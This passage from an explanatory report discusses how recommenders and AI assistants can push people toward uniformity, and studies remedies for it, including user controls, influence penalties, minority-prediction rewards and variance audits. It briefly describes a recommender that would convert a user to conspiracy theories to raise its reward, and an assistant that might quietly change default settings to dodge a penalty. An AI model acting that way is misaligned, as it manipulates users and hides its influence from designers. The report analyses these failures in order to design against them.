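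| The person now, with no planning ahead | Can still favor influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as with no action | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points when it first shows him one, then gains 100 points at every later step because he has changed. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If only his initial judgment counts, the system won't show him conspiracy theories, but if he had believed in them from the start, it would keep showing them even if he later changed his mind.

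Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one. The last row of the table is the most cautious option because it allows influence only when every version of the person would accept it, which rules out any influence on Bob.

A more practical option is to let users say what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". Its basic score is

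score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

where w is the weight on the request. A language model judges how well sample films fit sample requests, and a smaller model learns to reproduce those judgments. The system then needs only one language-model calculation per request, instead of one for every film in the catalog.

In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, *CTRL-Rec* increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations, without reducing engagement. The study was small, and it tested control over recommendations rather than a penalty on preference change. Explaining one's tastes takes less effort with CTRL-Rec, which should preserve some variety if the model of AI-assisted writing is right. But people rarely use the controls that platforms already offer, and their requests reflect whatever influence the system has already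 had on them. The platform also sets w unless it lets users choose it.

### Making influence more expensive

If an agent can influence a person, its objective can penalize that influence. In the earlier example, the agent could leave a person free, constrain them to a routine, or ask about their plans. When asking left a variance of 2, the agent constrained the person once β, the weight on variance, exceeded 1/2. If the objective also deducts one point for constraining someone, constraint scores 8 − β and asking still scores 9.5 − 2β, so the agent keeps asking until β reaches 1.5.

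It is difficult to decide which forms of pressure to penalize. An assistant that loses points for each reminder may change the default settings instead, and the designer might not notice. Giving people alternatives doesn't require the designer to list every tactic. When people can switch to a rival platform, or write without AI, they can refuse demands that are too burdensome.

### Paying for accurate minority predictions

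An institution that penalizes people for being unusual can counter that penalty by rewarding those who are unusual and right, provided it can check who was right. In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2016) propose rewarding people who predict correctly when most others are wrong.

In one model, many independent factors, some more important than others, determine a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a company's profits will rise. Each person watches one factor and votes according to what they see, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Over time, people copy those who earn more.

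Suppose there are only three factors, each equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and profits rise if at least two are favorable. If everyone watches the first factor, the group is right 75% of the time. If a third of the group watches each factor, it is always right.

A fixed payment for every correct vote gives people no reason to watch different factors, because each factor alone is right 75% of the time. If only correct minority votes earn money and everyone watches the first factor, nobody earns anything. Someone who switches to the second factor gets paid whenever the first is wrong, which happens 25% of the time.

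Mann and Helbing compared three payment schemes with an even spread of people across the factors, for problems with up to 10,000 factors.

| Scheme | Where people end up | Group accuracy with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment for each correct vote | Almost everyone watches the most important factor | Lower than with a shared payment |
| Correct voters share a fixed sum, as in a market | Nearly all watch the top 10% of factors | About 65% |
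| Even spread, with no incentive | The same number watch each factor | About 80% |
| Payment only for correct minority votes | Numbers match each factor's importance | Close to 100% |

These results come from a model, not an experiment with people. The payment scheme never rewards agreeing with the majority, so real forecasters who knew what the majority thought could earn money just by disagreeing every time. This can't happen in the model because everyone votes for what they observe. An employer using the scheme would at least have to keep predictions secret until everyone had submitted one.

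The scheme also pays out only when the group is wrong, so payments become very rare as the group approaches perfect accuracy. The simulation avoids this problem by rescaling rewards to keep the average constant, but a real employer would have to offer occasional large prizes, which people who dislike risk may not want to depend on.

Mann and Helbing exclude questions of taste because those questions have no correct answer. Their scheme could therefore work for economic forecasters or stock analysts, but it can't protect variety in music or writing style.

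### An audit for convergence

None of these changes guarantees that people will stay different, so a designer also has to measure what happens. Suppose a company introduces a scheduling assistant and finds that the total variance in people's working hours has fallen from 13 to 9, or 31%. Three very different changes could produce that figure:

| | Between-person variance | Within-person variance | Total |
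|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| After, if people became more alike | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| After, if each person became steadier | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| After, if both happened | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Suppose between-person variance falls by 44%, from 9 to 5, while within-person variance stays at 4. Total variance then falls from 13 to 9, entirely because people's averages have moved closer together. A company that logged only the total couldn't tell whether people had become more alike or each person had become steadier.

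The company should therefore log the following figures for several weeks before deployment and again afterward:

| Figure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Each person's average and number of observations | To calculate between-person variance |
| Each person's variance around their own average | To detect a shift toward routine |
| Variance of the group's total | To detect people acting at the same time |
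| Error of one forecasting method, trained on equal amounts of data from each period | To detect a change in predictability |
| What the system showed each person or asked of them | To find out how it could have influenced them |
| Who joined and who left | To check that the group is the same |

The calculation needs a correction when there are few observations per person. Chance adds variance to the measured averages, equal to the within-person variance divided by the number of observations per person. For example, if the within-person variance is 4 and each person has four observations, true averages with a variance of 9 will produce measured averages with a variance of about 9 + 4/4, or 10. The company should subtract the extra 1. Otherwise, a fall in within-person variance would also look like convergence.

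Departures can also shift the variance, even when no individual changes. If five people average 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26, the variance of their averages is 18. If the first and last leave, it falls to 6. The main comparison should therefore cover only people present in both periods, with a separate record of who left and how unusual they were.

Even with these corrections, a before-and-after comparison doesn't show what the assistant caused. Working hours might converge because of a new school timetable or a busy season. The company should randomly assign some people to a version without the variance penalty and measure both groups over the same weeks. If between-person variance falls from 9 to 8 without the penalty, the penalty accounts for about 3 points of the 4-point drop in the group that has it. A third group without the assistant would show how much the assistant changes variance without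 the penalty.

The groups shouldn't share training data. If the system retrains on everyone's behavior, convergence in one group can affect what the other group sees and hide part of the effect.

Small groups may not give a clear answer. If people's averages follow a normal distribution with a true variance of 9, the estimated variance is typically off by about 1.8 with 50 people and 0.6 with 500. Long-term effects are also hard to predict because live tests often run for only a few weeks, as Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out.

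### Does protecting variety override what people want?

A diversity term can make a system show people things they don't want. At λ = 0.99, Steck's top-ten lists contained fewer than half as many of the films people had watched. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that some users may prefer popular items to a calibrated list, and that calibration could suppress important stories on a news site.

But a less varied list isn't always closer to what a person wants. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) returns to Steck's user and assumes they want romance on 70% of evenings and action on 30%, and can watch only one film. A film in the wrong genre for that evening is worth nothing, while the values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution, so most are small and a few are large.

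The user picks the best suitable film, so each extra film in a genre helps less than the one before. With this distribution, the kth romance adds 0.7/k to the expected value of the evening and the kth action film adds 0.3/k. The seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, while an eighth romance would add 0.0875. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films. Its expected value is about 2.37, compared with 2.05 for ten romances.

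Here the varied list serves the user better, even without a diversity term. If the user watched all ten films in one evening, ten romances would be best. A designer therefore has to know how people use a list to judge whether variety makes the list worse for them. When that is unclear, a small diversity weight that users can change or turn off is less likely to give them lists they don't want than a large fixed one.

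A personal target can also protect variation that should be penalized. If the target were each nurse's own average dose, a nurse who always gave 60 milligrams of a drug instead of the correct 50 would incur no penalty. The target should instead be the patient's correct dose, with only medically safe deviations allowed. Nurses could still differ in how they talk to patients or organize their rounds.
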